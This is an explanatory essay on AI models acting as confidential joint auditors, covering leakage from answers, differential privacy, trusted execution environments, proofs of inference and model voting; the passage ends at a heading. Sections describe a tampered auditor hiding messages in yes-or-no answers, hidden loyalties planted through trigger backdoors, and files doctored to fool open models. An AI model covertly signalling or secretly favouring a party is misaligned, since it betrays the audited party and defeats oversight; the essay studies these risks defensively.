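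- Access: A opened 11 of 12 systems. On 12 August it refused cloud account 7, which holds 60 of the 40,000 listed runs, because of another customer's contract. The host confirmed directly that the account used 2,100 processor-hours. Four short training runs would need about 320.
- Assumptions: A's list of runs is complete, and the systems it connected are genuine. The auditor found no signs of interference.
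- Appeals: A contested three flags. The auditor accepted two appeals at the first attempt and one at the second.
- Redactions: one, the name of A's other customer. It does not affect any answer.
- Unresolved disagreement: A believes that the broker's dataset came from a public source. The broker has not replied.
- Limits on use: only A, B and their arbitrator may rely on this report. It does not establish that A broke its promise. Because the request for account 7 remained open for 14 days, the plan has allowed B to treat the claim as unproven since 26 August.

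## How much can the answers give away?

A agreed to the audit because B would see only the answers. But B can combine those answers with each other and with what it already knows to infer more about A's secrets than the agreed answers contain. This extra information is called leakage. The hospital group is entitled to know whether A trained on its notes, but not how large A's models are, what they cost or which other hospitals A works for.

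### Counting the possible answers

A report of *k* yes-or-no answers can give B at most *k* bits of information, because there are only 2^*k* possible sets of answers. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves the general rule that a program with *N* possible outputs reveals at most log₂ *N* bits. If the auditor can also reply "cannot tell", the four hospital questions have 81 possible sets of answers, which reveal at most about 6.3 bits. This figure includes the agreed answers themselves, so it is an upper limit on the leakage. The limit does not depend on how much the auditor has read or how reliably the model withholds confidential information, as long as ordinary code enforces the format and B sees nothing else.

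An answer that B expected reveals less information. If B is 99 per cent sure that the auditor will answer no, the answer reveals 0.08 bits on average, by the entropy formula used earlier for requests. A "no" would reveal only 0.01 bits, while a "yes" would reveal 6.6. In an extreme case, *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) calculates that testing one guess at a random 64-bit password leaks about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average, because the guess will almost certainly be wrong.

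Averages can hide a serious risk. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* shows this by comparing two programs that handle a 64-bit secret. The first reveals the whole secret one time in eight and almost nothing otherwise, an average of 8.2 bits. The second leaks more on average because it always reveals the same nine bits, but an observer still has almost no chance of guessing the other 55.

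Smith therefore prefers to measure leakage by the chance of guessing the secret in one try. Averaged over the possible answers, one yes or no can at most double that chance. Ten can multiply it by 1,024, which is enough to expose many commercial secrets. Suppose A makes a device whose unit cost is a whole number of dollars between 1 and 1,024, and B is negotiating the price. B asks whether the cost is above 512 dollars, then halves the remaining range with each further question. After ten answers B knows the exact cost. If B had instead asked ten questions of the form "Is it exactly 400 dollars?", it would have found the cost only about 1 per cent of the time. Both sets of questions have the same ten-bit limit, so A has to look at what B asks as well as how many questions there are.

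### Leaks that a one-bit limit does not stop

An output limit usually applies to a single audit, but B may order many. One yes or no a week adds up to 52 bits a year. The date an answer changes can also reveal information. For example, B might ask every week whether A has spent more than 100 million dollars on computing since January. If the answer first becomes yes in week 31, B can infer that A spends about 3.2 million dollars a week, although no single answer contained that figure.

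*Private Vulnerability Testing for User Oversharing* (Boyd, Sastry and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that warns people if the personal details they have posted online fit too few others. To limit what its answers reveal, the service reports only whether the number of matching people is below a threshold. Users can choose each question based on earlier answers, and the data change between questions, so Boyd and colleagues require the privacy guarantee to cover the system's whole lifetime.

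B can also word a question so that its answer reveals a trade secret. "Did A use B's files, or train any model for more than a million processor-hours?" looks like a question about B's files. But if B is already fairly sure that A did not use them, it learns from the answer whether A has done a training run that large. A lawyer would probably notice that, but some combinations of questions are much harder to spot. *Query Auditing*, a university lecture by Shmatikov, gives three equations that can be read as questions about four projects, W, X, Y and Z, each of which either uses a secret technique or does not. B asks how many of X, Y and W use it, then how many of Y and Z, then how many of X and Z, and the answer is one each time. Although each question is about a group, B can work out whether each project uses the technique. X and Y must be alike, since each is the opposite of Z. If both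 used the technique, the first answer would be at least two, so neither does, and W and Z do.

Answers about small groups can identify a person. Smith calculates this risk for a two-candidate election in which every voter decides by tossing a coin. With three voters, someone who knows only the tally has a 50 per cent chance of guessing every vote correctly. With six voters the chance is 11 per cent, and with 20 it is about 0.002 per cent.

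B's outside knowledge makes it easier to work out confidential facts from the answers. If B has heard from a supplier that the device costs either $410 or $590, it needs one question instead of ten to find the cost. Boyd and colleagues recall that Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov identified people in a Netflix dataset of film ratings from 500,000 users by comparing it with public reviews on IMDb. A can't list everything B knows, so it can't be certain that an answer is harmless.

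Finally, B can learn from how the audit proceeds. Shumailov and colleagues note that an attacker who times a cryptographic operation in a TEE may be able to deduce the secret key, and they expect their own design to have similar weaknesses. In a joint audit, B might infer that A has few files if the report arrives after two days instead of ten, or that the auditor was suspicious if it made many requests.

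Refusals can be just as informative. Shmatikov describes an example by the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim, in which a database refuses any question whose answer would expose one of its three secret numbers. A user asks for their sum and receives 15. The user then asks for the largest, and the database refuses. That answer would expose a number only if all three were 5, so the refusal reveals all three.

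### How much a free-text report could carry

The limits above assume short answers in a fixed format. If the auditor writes its own explanation, B can receive far more information. As a rough estimate, if the auditor chooses each word from 1,000 equally likely ones, each word carries about 10 bits. A 500-word report could then carry about 5,000 bits, nearly 800 times as much as the four hospital answers.

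Real sentences are more predictable than that, so the true figure is lower. But even 40 free choices between two equally natural words, such as "began" and "started", would carry 40 bits, enough to pick out one item from a trillion. Someone at A who read the report before its release would see nothing wrong with it.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to set the format of every answer in advance. Shumailov and colleagues suggest writing the permitted outputs as a formal grammar and enforcing it in a separate TEE, so that the model cannot change the rule. A and B could also make the access statement a form. For each of A's 12 systems, the form would record that A opened it or give one of four agreed reasons for refusing, which adds at most 28 bits. But the form has no place for anything unexpected. In the specimen report, the cloud host confirmed that the account A refused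 to open had used 2,100 processor-hours. With a form, B would learn this only if the parties had thought to include it.

A lifetime budget limits what B can collect over many audits. Each question should count against the budget according to its number of possible answers, since a question with 1,000 possible answers can reveal ten times as much as a yes-or-no question. The budget should also cover every relying organisation that might share what it learns. If A's sixty hospital groups each received answers to the four questions and pooled them, they would hold up to 380 bits. A might allow only 100 bits a year in total, but then each group could ask just one question. With a small budget, B might also be tempted to save its questions, and might run out before it has a real reason for suspicion.

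Before signing, A and B can compare the wording of each question with the earlier ones and ask what B would learn from each possible answer. They can also fix the thresholds. Boyd and colleagues do not let users choose their own thresholds, because someone could find the exact number by repeating the question with different ones. Fixed thresholds stop B from finding A's unit cost this way, but if the agreed threshold is 500 dollars and B's decision depends on whether the cost is above 600, the answer may be useless. A can also misuse the review by objecting to a question because it fears the true answer.

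A minimum group size, such as the monitoring prototype's rule of withholding any count below three, protects people in small groups. But it would also conceal a breach that affected two patients, and it does not stop someone from comparing two large groups. If B learns that seven engineers objected to a project, that six of them were hired before May, and that only one engineer has joined since then, B knows that the new engineer objected, even though both counts pass the minimum. According to *Diffix-Birch* (2018), researchers showed in 1979 that an analyst with no prior knowledge could learn a great deal about individuals by combining exact answers in this way.

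To stop refusals from revealing information about the data, the auditor can decide whether to answer without looking at the data. Shmatikov's lecture draws on a 2005 paper by Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Nissim, who call this simulatable auditing. Once such a system has released the sum of the three numbers, it refuses to give the largest, whatever the numbers are. The user learns nothing from the refusal, because anyone could have predicted it. However, the system also refuses when the answer would have been safe, as it would with the numbers 1, 4 and 10. In a joint audit, the parties could similarly list in advance the types of question that the auditor will never answer.

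Timing is easier to deal with. The operator can deliver every report on a fixed date and leave out the number of requests. But if the auditor finds a breach on the second day, B may have to wait a fortnight to warn its patients.

The redaction rules let A read the draft before B does. This gives A a last chance to catch a secret that the other safeguards missed, but B has to wait longer for the report.

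### When differential privacy helps

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much an answer can depend on any one record, such as one person's file or one training run. A program usually achieves it by adding random noise to its answers. *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (2010) describes the guarantee as a comparison between the full data and the same data without one individual. In symbols, the program *M* must satisfy

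Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

for every two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and every set *S* of possible answers. The number ε sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any answer by at most about 10.5 per cent. If ε is 1, it can multiply that probability by up to 2.7.

This works well for large totals. Suppose B asks how many of A's 40,000 runs used customer data, and the true number is 12,000. With ε at 0.1, the usual method for counts adds noise that changes the answer by less than 30 about 95 per cent of the time. B learns roughly how common the practice is but almost nothing about any particular run.

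Adding noise would make the answer to the main question in the hospital example unreliable, because a single forbidden run changes the correct answer from no to yes. Let *p* be the probability that the auditor answers correctly, both when there is one forbidden run and when there are none. It then answers yes with probability *p* in the first case and 1 − *p* in the second. Differential privacy requires *p* ≤ e^ε × (1 − *p*), so if ε is 1, the auditor can be right at most 73 per cent of the time. To be right 99 per cent of the time, it would need an ε of about 4.6, which lets one record change the probability of an answer by a factor of 99 and so gives very little protection. Boyd and colleagues decided against adding noise for a similar reason, since their users need to know exactly which side of a threshold they are on.

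Repeated questions also weaken the protection. If B can ask the same question many times and get fresh noise each time, it can average the noise away, so the parties need a limit on the total ε across all answers. Ten answers at 0.1 each add up to 1. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that small groups stand out more and may need more noise, and that there is no simple rule for balancing privacy against usefulness.

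Differential privacy protects individual records, but many of A's secrets are totals. A competitor can still learn how A works from a noisy count of 12,000 runs. To protect totals, A has to rely on restricting the questions.

### An auditor that hides a message in its answers

So far B has drawn inferences from honest answers. An auditor that someone has tampered with, or a model with a hidden instruction, could also send B a message on purpose. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a system the United States was considering in 1978 that would let the Soviet Union count the missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviet Union needed digital signatures to tell that the messages were genuine, but those signatures could carry information that nobody could detect. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo out of 1,000. At first the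 method could hide only a couple of bits, but by 1998 it could potentially hide a couple of hundred.

A joint auditor could hide a message even in a single yes or no. B, or someone working for it at the operator, might secretly instruct the auditor to raise a false alarm on question 3 if A uses a certain training technique. Even if A appeals and proves the alarm wrong, B has already learned that A uses the technique. The basic bound still holds, so the four answers can carry at most 6.3 bits, including any hidden message. This is a strong reason to keep the set of possible answers small, especially if one side does not fully trust the model.

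A would find such a signal hard to prove, because one deliberate false alarm looks like an ordinary mistake. Repeated audits might reveal a pattern, but only after the auditor had sent several signals. If an honest auditor raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of audits and its mistakes are independent, it would raise three or more in only about one in 2,000 sets of four audits.

Several precautions would make signalling harder:

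- B receives no flags until A's appeals are over, and the number of appeals goes only to the arbitrator. B then gets its answer later and cannot see whether A tried many explanations before one succeeded.
- Five models from different developers vote on each answer, and ordinary code releases only the majority result. At least three would have to carry the same hidden instruction to change an answer. This costs about five times as much computing, and honest models may also outvote the one that noticed a real breach.
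- Ordinary code that A has inspected draws the random sample, formats the report and signs it. Otherwise the auditor could use any of these steps to send a message. If the model chose the 299 "random" runs itself and the report listed them, the choice alone could carry about 2,500 bits.

### How much explanation does B need?

The more the auditor explains, the easier it is for B to judge the result, and the more of A's business B can see. Adding one item at a time to the hospital report shows how quickly its capacity grows:

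| What B receives | Most it could carry | What B can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| One yes or no | 1 bit | Accept or reject the whole claim |
| Answers to the four questions, including "cannot tell" | 6.3 bits | See which part of the claim failed |
| The answers and the access form | About 34 bits | Judge whether a "no" followed a thorough search |
| All of this and a 500-word explanation | About 5,000 bits | Follow the reasoning and look for mistakes |

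The access form seems worth including, since its 28 bits reveal only which systems A refused to open and why. The free text is harder to justify when the answer is no, because B could get much of the same assurance from the auditor's error rates on invented files, which reveal nothing about A.

B needs more detail when the answer is yes, because it may have to warn patients and must know which ones. Much of what B needs concerns its own records. The auditor could list the numbers of the 412 notes it found in a training set, and B could look up the patients without learning what A was building. Ordinary code would check that every number on the list belonged to a note B had supplied. The choice of notes could still carry a hidden message, but B could act on the list and A would reveal little about its methods.

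The conflict is greatest when a finding depends on judgement. Suppose the auditor concludes that A's invented notes derive from B's real ones. The most convincing evidence would be a few pairs of notes side by side, but A's notes might show how A generates training data, which could be one of its most valuable secrets. The auditor could instead show the pairs to an expert chosen by the arbitrator and tell B only whether the expert agrees. This second opinion would reveal only one more bit of information to B, but A would have to trust another person with the evidence.

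## Why should either side trust the model and the machine it runs on?

An output limit controls what B receives, but A's files still pass through a machine that somebody operates and a model that somebody trained. A needs to know that nobody can copy the files along the way. B needs to know that the answer came from the auditor it agreed to. Both sides depend on four things, which can fail separately:

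| What they depend on | How it could fail | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Copies A's files, or reruns the audit until A passes | A TEE that shuts the operator out, and a contract that makes it liable |
| Hardware | Someone reads the protected memory or forges the chip's signature | A site that neither A nor B controls |
| Software | A bug leaks files or changes an answer | Code that both sides have read and can rebuild |
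| Model | Misjudges a file, or secretly favours one side | Trials on invented files, and a second model |

### A model in the role of trusted third party

Shumailov and colleagues, who proposed the yes-or-no check for unencrypted passwords, call the general design a Trusted Capable Model Environment (TCME). They argue that a model can take the place of a trusted third party under three conditions:

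- Statelessness: the model keeps nothing it has read, so no later user can get A's secrets out of it.
- Information flow control: fixed rules decide what goes in and out, and the parties can verify that the right model, prompt and rules are in force.
- Trustworthiness and capability: the model can do the task, and it behaves as the parties expect.

A would have to rely on a human intermediary's honesty, but with a TCME it relies mainly on the model having no memory to keep secrets in and no channel to send them through. In an extreme version, engineers would build an open-weight model into a chip, X-ray the chip to compare it with the blueprints, put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and finally cut the power to erase its memory.

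Shumailov and colleagues consider all three conditions only partly achievable today, and the first two are harder for a joint auditor to meet. It has to keep one file in memory while it reads the next, so the parties can erase its memory only when the audit ends. They can't isolate it either, because it sends enquiries to cloud hosts and data brokers. Ordinary code should restrict these messages as strictly as it restricts the report.

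Unlike a cryptographic circuit, a TCME needs no more computation when the question is vague. For small, exact questions, cryptography or ordinary code is still the better choice, as the graph-colouring test of Gemini 1.5 Flash illustrates. The model's overall accuracy was 35 per cent, but it recognised only 14 per cent of the correct colourings, so an auditor with the same record would raise a false alarm on six out of seven honest organisations. Of the colourings it approved, 17 per cent were wrong.

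The prompt may have contributed to the error. It gave the colours as 1 to 3, but its example used 0, 1 and 2, so the model could have rejected a correct colouring for containing an illegal colour. A few lines of code that compare each pair of neighbours would determine exactly whether the colouring is correct.

### From measuring the code to releasing the files

Shumailov and colleagues expect the first TCMEs to run inside TEEs. *Attestable Audits* sets out how two parties who distrust each other can load their secrets into one. In the hospital case, the steps would be roughly these:

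1. A and B each build the auditor's software from the agreed source code and calculate its fingerprint, which they write into the plan.
2. The operator starts the software in a TEE, and the chip calculates fingerprints of everything it has loaded.
3. The software creates two keys inside the TEE. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which never leaves the TEE, can decrypt it.
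4. The chip issues a hardware attestation. This contains the fingerprints and the public key, and the chip signs it with a secret key that only genuine chips from that manufacturer should have.
5. A checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those in the plan. If anything differs, A sends nothing.
6. If everything matches, A encrypts its files with a new key, encrypts that key with the TEE's public key and sends both. The TEE can now read the files, but the operator can't.
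7. When the audit ends, the TEE signs the answers together with fingerprints of the model, the questions and the files. B checks this signature.

The last step matters most to B, because it lets B compare the files' fingerprints with the commitments A handed over earlier. But a matching code fingerprint shows only that the TEE loaded the agreed code. If that code has a bug that writes file names to a public log, the fingerprint will still match, so both sides have to read and test the code.

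Some of the operator's tools may be trade secrets that it will not let A or B read. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that a public model could inspect this private code inside the TEE and report whether it breaks the rules, which they call a "soft guarantee". The inspection would probably catch a careless leak, but A and B would then have to rely on another model that could be wrong.

### Can the operator prove that it deleted the files?

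Nobody can prove directly that every copy of a file is gone, but a hardware attestation supports an indirect argument. If only the TEE could ever read the files, the operator has no readable copies to delete. In *Attestable Audits*, each user session starts in a fresh TEE with blank memory and no permanent storage. The private key is lost when the TEE shuts down, so the operator cannot decrypt any encrypted copies it kept.

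The attestation describes what the TEE loaded but does not record the shutdown, so A still has to infer the deletion from the code. If someone broke into the TEE during the audit, shutting it down would not recover what they took. Large models also need graphics processors (GPUs), which have had weaker protection. Shumailov and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the TEE features of Nvidia's H100 and H200 had no mechanism to keep memory contents confidential or to ensure that nothing remained afterwards. Operators had to isolate the machine and switch it off and on between sessions. A should ask for the same in the plan unless newer hardware makes it unnecessary.

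### Two trials and their costs

The demonstration mentioned earlier, by the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), Anthropic and OpenMined, covered part of this process. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the exercise imitated a case where the institute must hide its biology questions from a developer, and the developer must hide its model from the institute. The questions and the model went into a TEE, which certified that it had run only the code both sides approved. Anthropic could read that code but not the questions. Once the model and questions were in place, the evaluation took less than two hours.

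The questions came from a public dataset, and the model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and anyone can download, so neither side had a secret to lose or a reason to attack the TEE. Beers and Toner conclude that the basic research problems are solved and that larger models mainly need more engineering. They may be right about a benchmark, where both sides know in advance what the code will do. They don't give the cost of the exercise.

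*Attestable Audits* ran a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to fit in an Amazon TEE that had no GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) cost 5.80 dollars. The same work cost 2.61 dollars on similar processors without a TEE and 0.12 dollars on a GPU. The paper's headline figure, 21.7 times the GPU cost, is for the processors without a TEE. With the TEE, the ratio is about 48.

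If each of A's 40,000 run records is 1,000 tokens long, reading them all in the TEE at these rates would cost about 2,300 dollars and take one machine more than eight months. A hundred machines could do it in two and a half days for the same money, so neither cost nor time is a serious obstacle. The size of the model is more of a problem. The compressed version answered 51 per cent of the questions correctly on a general-knowledge test, compared with 59 per cent for the full version on a GPU, and neither would make a good investigator. According to the paper, GPUs with TEE features could reduce the extra cost to about five times. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) notes that some AI chips already offer hardware attestation.

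### What attacks on the hardware have broken

All of these guarantees require the chip's secrets to stay hidden, but researchers have repeatedly extracted them. *Attestable Audits* lists three kinds of attack. An attacker can measure side effects such as timing, interfere with the TEE while it runs, or make the processor treat two addresses as the same piece of memory. Manufacturers can often respond with an update, as AMD did to the memory attack. Because the attestation covers the firmware, A can then refuse to send files to a machine that lacks the update.

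Physical attacks are harder to fix. In 2025, several academic teams defeated TEEs on Intel and AMD chips by placing cheap devices between a server's processor and its memory. Some attacks exposed the data inside, and others extracted keys used to sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can make an ordinary computer pass for a TEE. Intel and AMD replied that they don't promise protection against this kind of physical attack. *Attestable Audits* had relied on memory encryption to stop even an attacker with physical access, which now looks too optimistic for those chips.

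Stolen data harms A, while a forged attestation harms B because the forger can attach it to any report. The machine therefore should not be in A's building unless B can guard it. A large cloud provider is a better host, since an attacker would have to get past its staff, and the provider would lose far more than one contract if customers learned of a breach. The plan should also name the specific machines, so that nobody can forge an attestation with a key stolen from a different one.

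A and B could repeat the audit on TEEs from several manufacturers, as *Attestable Audits* suggests. B could then rely on whichever manufacturer it trusts. A would take a greater risk, because any one broken TEE would be enough to leak its files.

### Proving which model gave an answer

Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that hardware attestation only moves trust to the chip manufacturer's keys and firmware. A cryptographic proof of inference (running a trained model) removes the need to trust the manufacturer. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's parameters and supplies, with each answer, a proof that those parameters produced it from the prompt.

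Roughly, the prover writes every intermediate value of the computation into polynomials, and the checker tests them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so if the checker chooses from *N* points, a false polynomial passes a test with probability at most *d*/*N*. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses sets of about 2¹²⁴ points or more, which makes that probability negligible.

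Anthropic released its own system, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it can prove about 110 tokens a second on one H100 processor, after 39 minutes of preparation for each model. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve would need about nine seconds. Sable, which Solberg published later that month, is slower but handles longer texts:

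| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Main model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion work on each token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Speed on one GPU | 110 tokens a second | 44 tokens a second |
| GPU time compared with running the model normally | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens in the tests |
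| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Hides the model's parameters | Yes | No |

The GPU-time figures use different baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient. Both systems look affordable for a supplier audit. For A's 40 million tokens of run records, one GPU would need about four days with FlashProve or ten and a half days with Sable. Sable would cost about 625 dollars at Solberg's price of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens.

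Ordinary models use rounded decimal arithmetic, whose results can vary slightly with the order of the additions. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so both systems replace the model with a whole-number version that is effectively a different model. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the FlashProve version's first choice at every token. Solberg's version picks the same next token as the original 86 per cent of the time and scores 1.4 percentage points lower on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. A and B should therefore measure the auditor's error rates on the whole-number version, because that is the one the proof covers.

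A more awkward problem is that checking a proof requires the prompt. The designers had in mind a customer who wrote the prompt and wants to know which model answered it. In a joint audit, the prompt contains A's confidential records, so B can't check the proof without seeing them. FlashProve hides the model's parameters, which may be public anyway, but not the records. The parties could give the proof to their arbitrator, or have a TEE check it and report only whether it passed. Using a TEE would mean trusting the hardware again, but checking a proof takes much less computation than running the model. FlashProve's checker takes 21 seconds on a single processor thread, so A and B could run it on several simple machines from different manufacturers.

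Even a perfect proof shows only that a particular model, given a particular text, produced a particular answer. If A forged the record, or the model mistakes an invented note for a real one, the proof will be valid but the answer wrong. The proof can also cover less of the answer than a reader assumes. By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token, which is enough for a one-word verdict as long as the model doesn't write out its reasoning first. Solberg points out that FlashProve accepts a reply that someone has cut short, so "No breach found, except in account 7" could become "No breach found". Sable prevents this because its proof covers the point where the model stops, and a fixed answer format would also prevent it.

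FlashProve is also still a research prototype. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's team wrote a computer-checkable mathematical proof of the protocol, but the team doesn't promise that the paper, the protocol in that proof and the running code match. Infobae reports that the time taken to generate a proof might leak information about the parameters.

### Cheaper proofs that check a sample

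Some researchers speed up verification by checking only part of the computation. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, cut the proving time for Llama-2-7B from minutes to milliseconds in exchange for a weaker guarantee. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes a method with a similar trade-off, based on secure multi-party computation, that is about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge proof on the same model.

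The arithmetic is the same as for the random checks of A's training runs. A provider that secretly uses a cheaper model gets almost every step wrong, so a few checks will expose it. Ten checks would find an error 99.9 per cent of the time if half the steps were wrong, but only 10 per cent of the time if 1 per cent of them were.

Song acknowledges that, with FlashProve-Next's default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would take 2,073 samples instead of 315, at about 6.6 times the cost. Sampling is reasonable for a customer who wants to check that it is getting the model it paid for. In an audit, however, the whole verdict may be one token, and an operator could help A by changing only that token. Sampled proofs could cover the routine reading, but the final answers need a complete check.

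### Open or closed?

An open-weight model suits a joint audit because both sides can run it for months before they sign and load it into a TEE themselves. Shumailov and colleagues think full attestation is impractical without open models and open-source software, because the parties need to know which model and software the fingerprints identify.

The drawback of an open model is that A can use its parameters to prepare a doctored file in advance. A can calculate which small changes to the file would move the auditor's answer furthest towards "no breach", instead of guessing which wording will work. Shumailov and colleagues warn that this could make open models the worse choice.

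A closed model prevents that calculation, but A can still practise by trial and error if the developer sells access. The developer might notice thousands of near-identical clinical notes, but it would have no duty to tell B. Only a model that A has never been able to use would prevent practice altogether. The arbitrator could keep a privately fine-tuned version for the final check, but A would then have to accept a verdict from a model it had never tested.

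Using a closed model also requires trusting its developer, which might swap the version, read A's files or have built in a bias. A published commitment with FlashProve proofs would reveal a swap. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces research on tools to protect both a model's parameters and its users' data, which could help stop the developer from reading A's files. Neither would reveal a bias that was already in the model's parameters when the developer committed to them.

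The worst kind of bias would be a hidden loyalty, where someone has trained the model to secretly favour one party. B has reason to worry about this in the hospital case because A is an AI developer, and the company behind a closed auditor could be A's supplier, investor or business partner. A also has reason to worry, because that company could be a competitor that would gain from a false alarm.

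Publishing the model's parameters doesn't rule out a hidden loyalty, since nobody can yet reliably detect one by inspecting them. Experiments have shown that a developer can train a model to behave differently when its input contains a certain trigger, and that ordinary safety training may not remove this behaviour. If the trigger were A's name, trials on files from invented companies would never set it off. A and B should therefore run the same test files with real names and with false ones and compare the answers. They could also choose a version released before they began negotiating, so that nobody could have trained it with this audit in mind. Ordinary code could remove possible triggers by replacing names and deleting odd strings of characters before the model reads a file, though this might also remove evidence.

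Open-weight models seem better for a claim like the hospital one. The parties can limit rehearsal by choosing the model at random after A has committed to its records, but they have no comparable way to limit a closed model's loyalty to its developer.

### Would a vote among several models help?

A vote among five models from different developers, suggested earlier as a defence against hidden messages, might also reduce mistakes. Suppose that each model misses 20 per cent of breaches and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest cases. As before, a false clearance costs B 19 million dollars, a false alarm costs A one million, and the chance that A broke its promise is 10 per cent. The average cost of mistakes then depends on how many models must flag a breach before the auditor reports one:

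| Rule | Average cost if the models' mistakes are independent | Average cost if one breach in ten fools every model |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no vote | $425,000 | $425,000 |
| At least one of five | $204,000 | $394,000 |
| At least two of five | $33,000 | $212,000 |
| At least three of five | $111,000 | $211,000 |

In the middle column, requiring only two flags costs less than a third as much as requiring a simple majority, because a missed breach costs far more than a false alarm. But two compromised models would then be enough to send B a hidden message by raising a false alarm.

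In the last column, each model still misses 20 per cent of breaches, but half of those misses are shared. Requiring two flags is now no better than requiring three. Around 190,000 dollars of the cost comes from breaches that every model misses, and adding twenty more models that miss the same breaches wouldn't reduce it.

The models are likely to share blind spots. Developers train on much of the same public text, and some train their models on the output of other models. If one search tool selects the files for all five models, none of them will see a file that the tool misses. A perfect forgery will also fool all five. A disguise that A has practised against one model may work on others, and all the models can misread an ambiguous question in the same way.

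A and B can measure part of this before they sign. Suppose each of the five models misses 20 of 100 invented breaches. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one breach escapes all five models is about 3 per cent. If the same ten breaches escape all five, the parties know that the models share a blind spot and can examine those ten for a common cause. To reduce the overlap, they should avoid models derived from the same earlier model, word each model's instructions differently and let each model choose its own files. They should also include at least one check that doesn't use a model, such as a reply from the cloud host.

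### A supplier check and a deal between states

In the hospital case, about 19 million dollars is at stake. The equipment for a physical attack on a TEE is cheap, but an attacker would also need an accomplice inside a cloud provider's data centre, and anyone caught would face prosecution. A TEE at a large provider, running open-weight models that both sides have tested, is probably enough. A's promise to compensate B would cover some of the remaining risk. Proofs of inference would add little for now, because a dishonest A could much more easily leave four runs off a list than replace the model inside a TEE.

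Governments have more ways to cheat. A state might get its agents into a data centre or force a chip manufacturer on its territory to hand over signing keys, so its rival would be unwise to rely on that manufacturer's attestations. Neither state would accept the other's closed model. They would need hardware that both had inspected and both guarded. They would also need something like Cankaya's network-tap design, in which computers trusted by different parties must all agree before any result leaves the building. To confirm deletion, they could destroy the memory chips in front of witnesses instead of relying on a signed statement.

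Proofs of inference suit states better than suppliers because they rest on mathematics that both governments can check. Anthropic's announcement, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026), suggests that such proofs could help in "verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements", or agreed limits on how fast companies develop AI. For example, a treaty might allow a data centre to run only approved models, and inspectors checking compliance would mainly need to know which model ran.

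An AI auditor's judgement should count for less in a treaty than in a supplier check. A government has the resources to spend years practising how to deceive every open-weight model on the list, and a false clearance could do far worse harm than a financial loss. The states could instead let each side's models search the records for anything suspicious and send human inspectors wherever either side's models flagged something. To stop one side from flagging everything, the treaty would have to limit the number of inspections each year, as arms control agreements have done.

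## How well can present AI models do the job?

A hardware attestation or a proof of inference can show B which model read A's files, but not whether that model is a competent auditor. Nobody appears to have tested an AI model on a complete audit of an organisation that was trying to deceive it. Researchers have separately tested most of the skills involved, usually on records that nobody had altered to fool the model.

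### Finding relevant documents

The law firm Redgrave ran a generative AI tool called aiR on 45,004 documents from an archive of the American opioid litigation. It also ran an older machine-learning tool on the same documents, which picked out some for junior lawyers to judge. An expert separately read a random 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant ones. By the expert's standard, aiR found 87.7 per cent of the relevant documents (its recall), and 28.6 per cent of the documents it selected were relevant (its precision). The older process had a recall of 64.4 per cent and a precision of 39.2 per cent.

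*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026), by Cormack and Grossman, argues that this comparison is unfair. In the older process, a document counted only if both the tool and a junior lawyer selected it, whereas no lawyer filtered aiR's choices. If the lawyers filter both, aiR's recall is 59.5 per cent and the older tool's is 64. If they filter neither, aiR finds 88 per cent of the relevant documents and the older tool 97, though the older tool needs far more human reading to get there. A version of the search method lawyers already use, trained on 2,000 of the junior lawyers' decisions, did about as well as aiR. Cormack and Grossman devised that method, so they have an interest in the result. The sample contained only 73 relevant documents, so aiR's true unfiltered recall could be anywhere from 78 to 94 per cent.

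The people disagreed with each other almost as much as the tools did. The junior lawyers rejected 34 per cent of the documents the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61 per cent of those the lawyers considered relevant. If A and B want an auditor to decide whether an invented note derives from a real one, they should first find out how often two human experts agree on the same notes.

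At aiR's precision, a person checking its selections would read about 10,000 of the 45,000 documents, which is a lot of work but possible. A bigger problem for an audit is that aiR would miss about an eighth of the relevant documents. In a lawsuit, several documents often contain the same evidence, so missing one may not matter, but in the hospital case a single email might be the only evidence of a breach. The people who wrote the opioid documents also had no reason to worry that an AI would read them, and A's engineers may be more careful.

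### Checking figures

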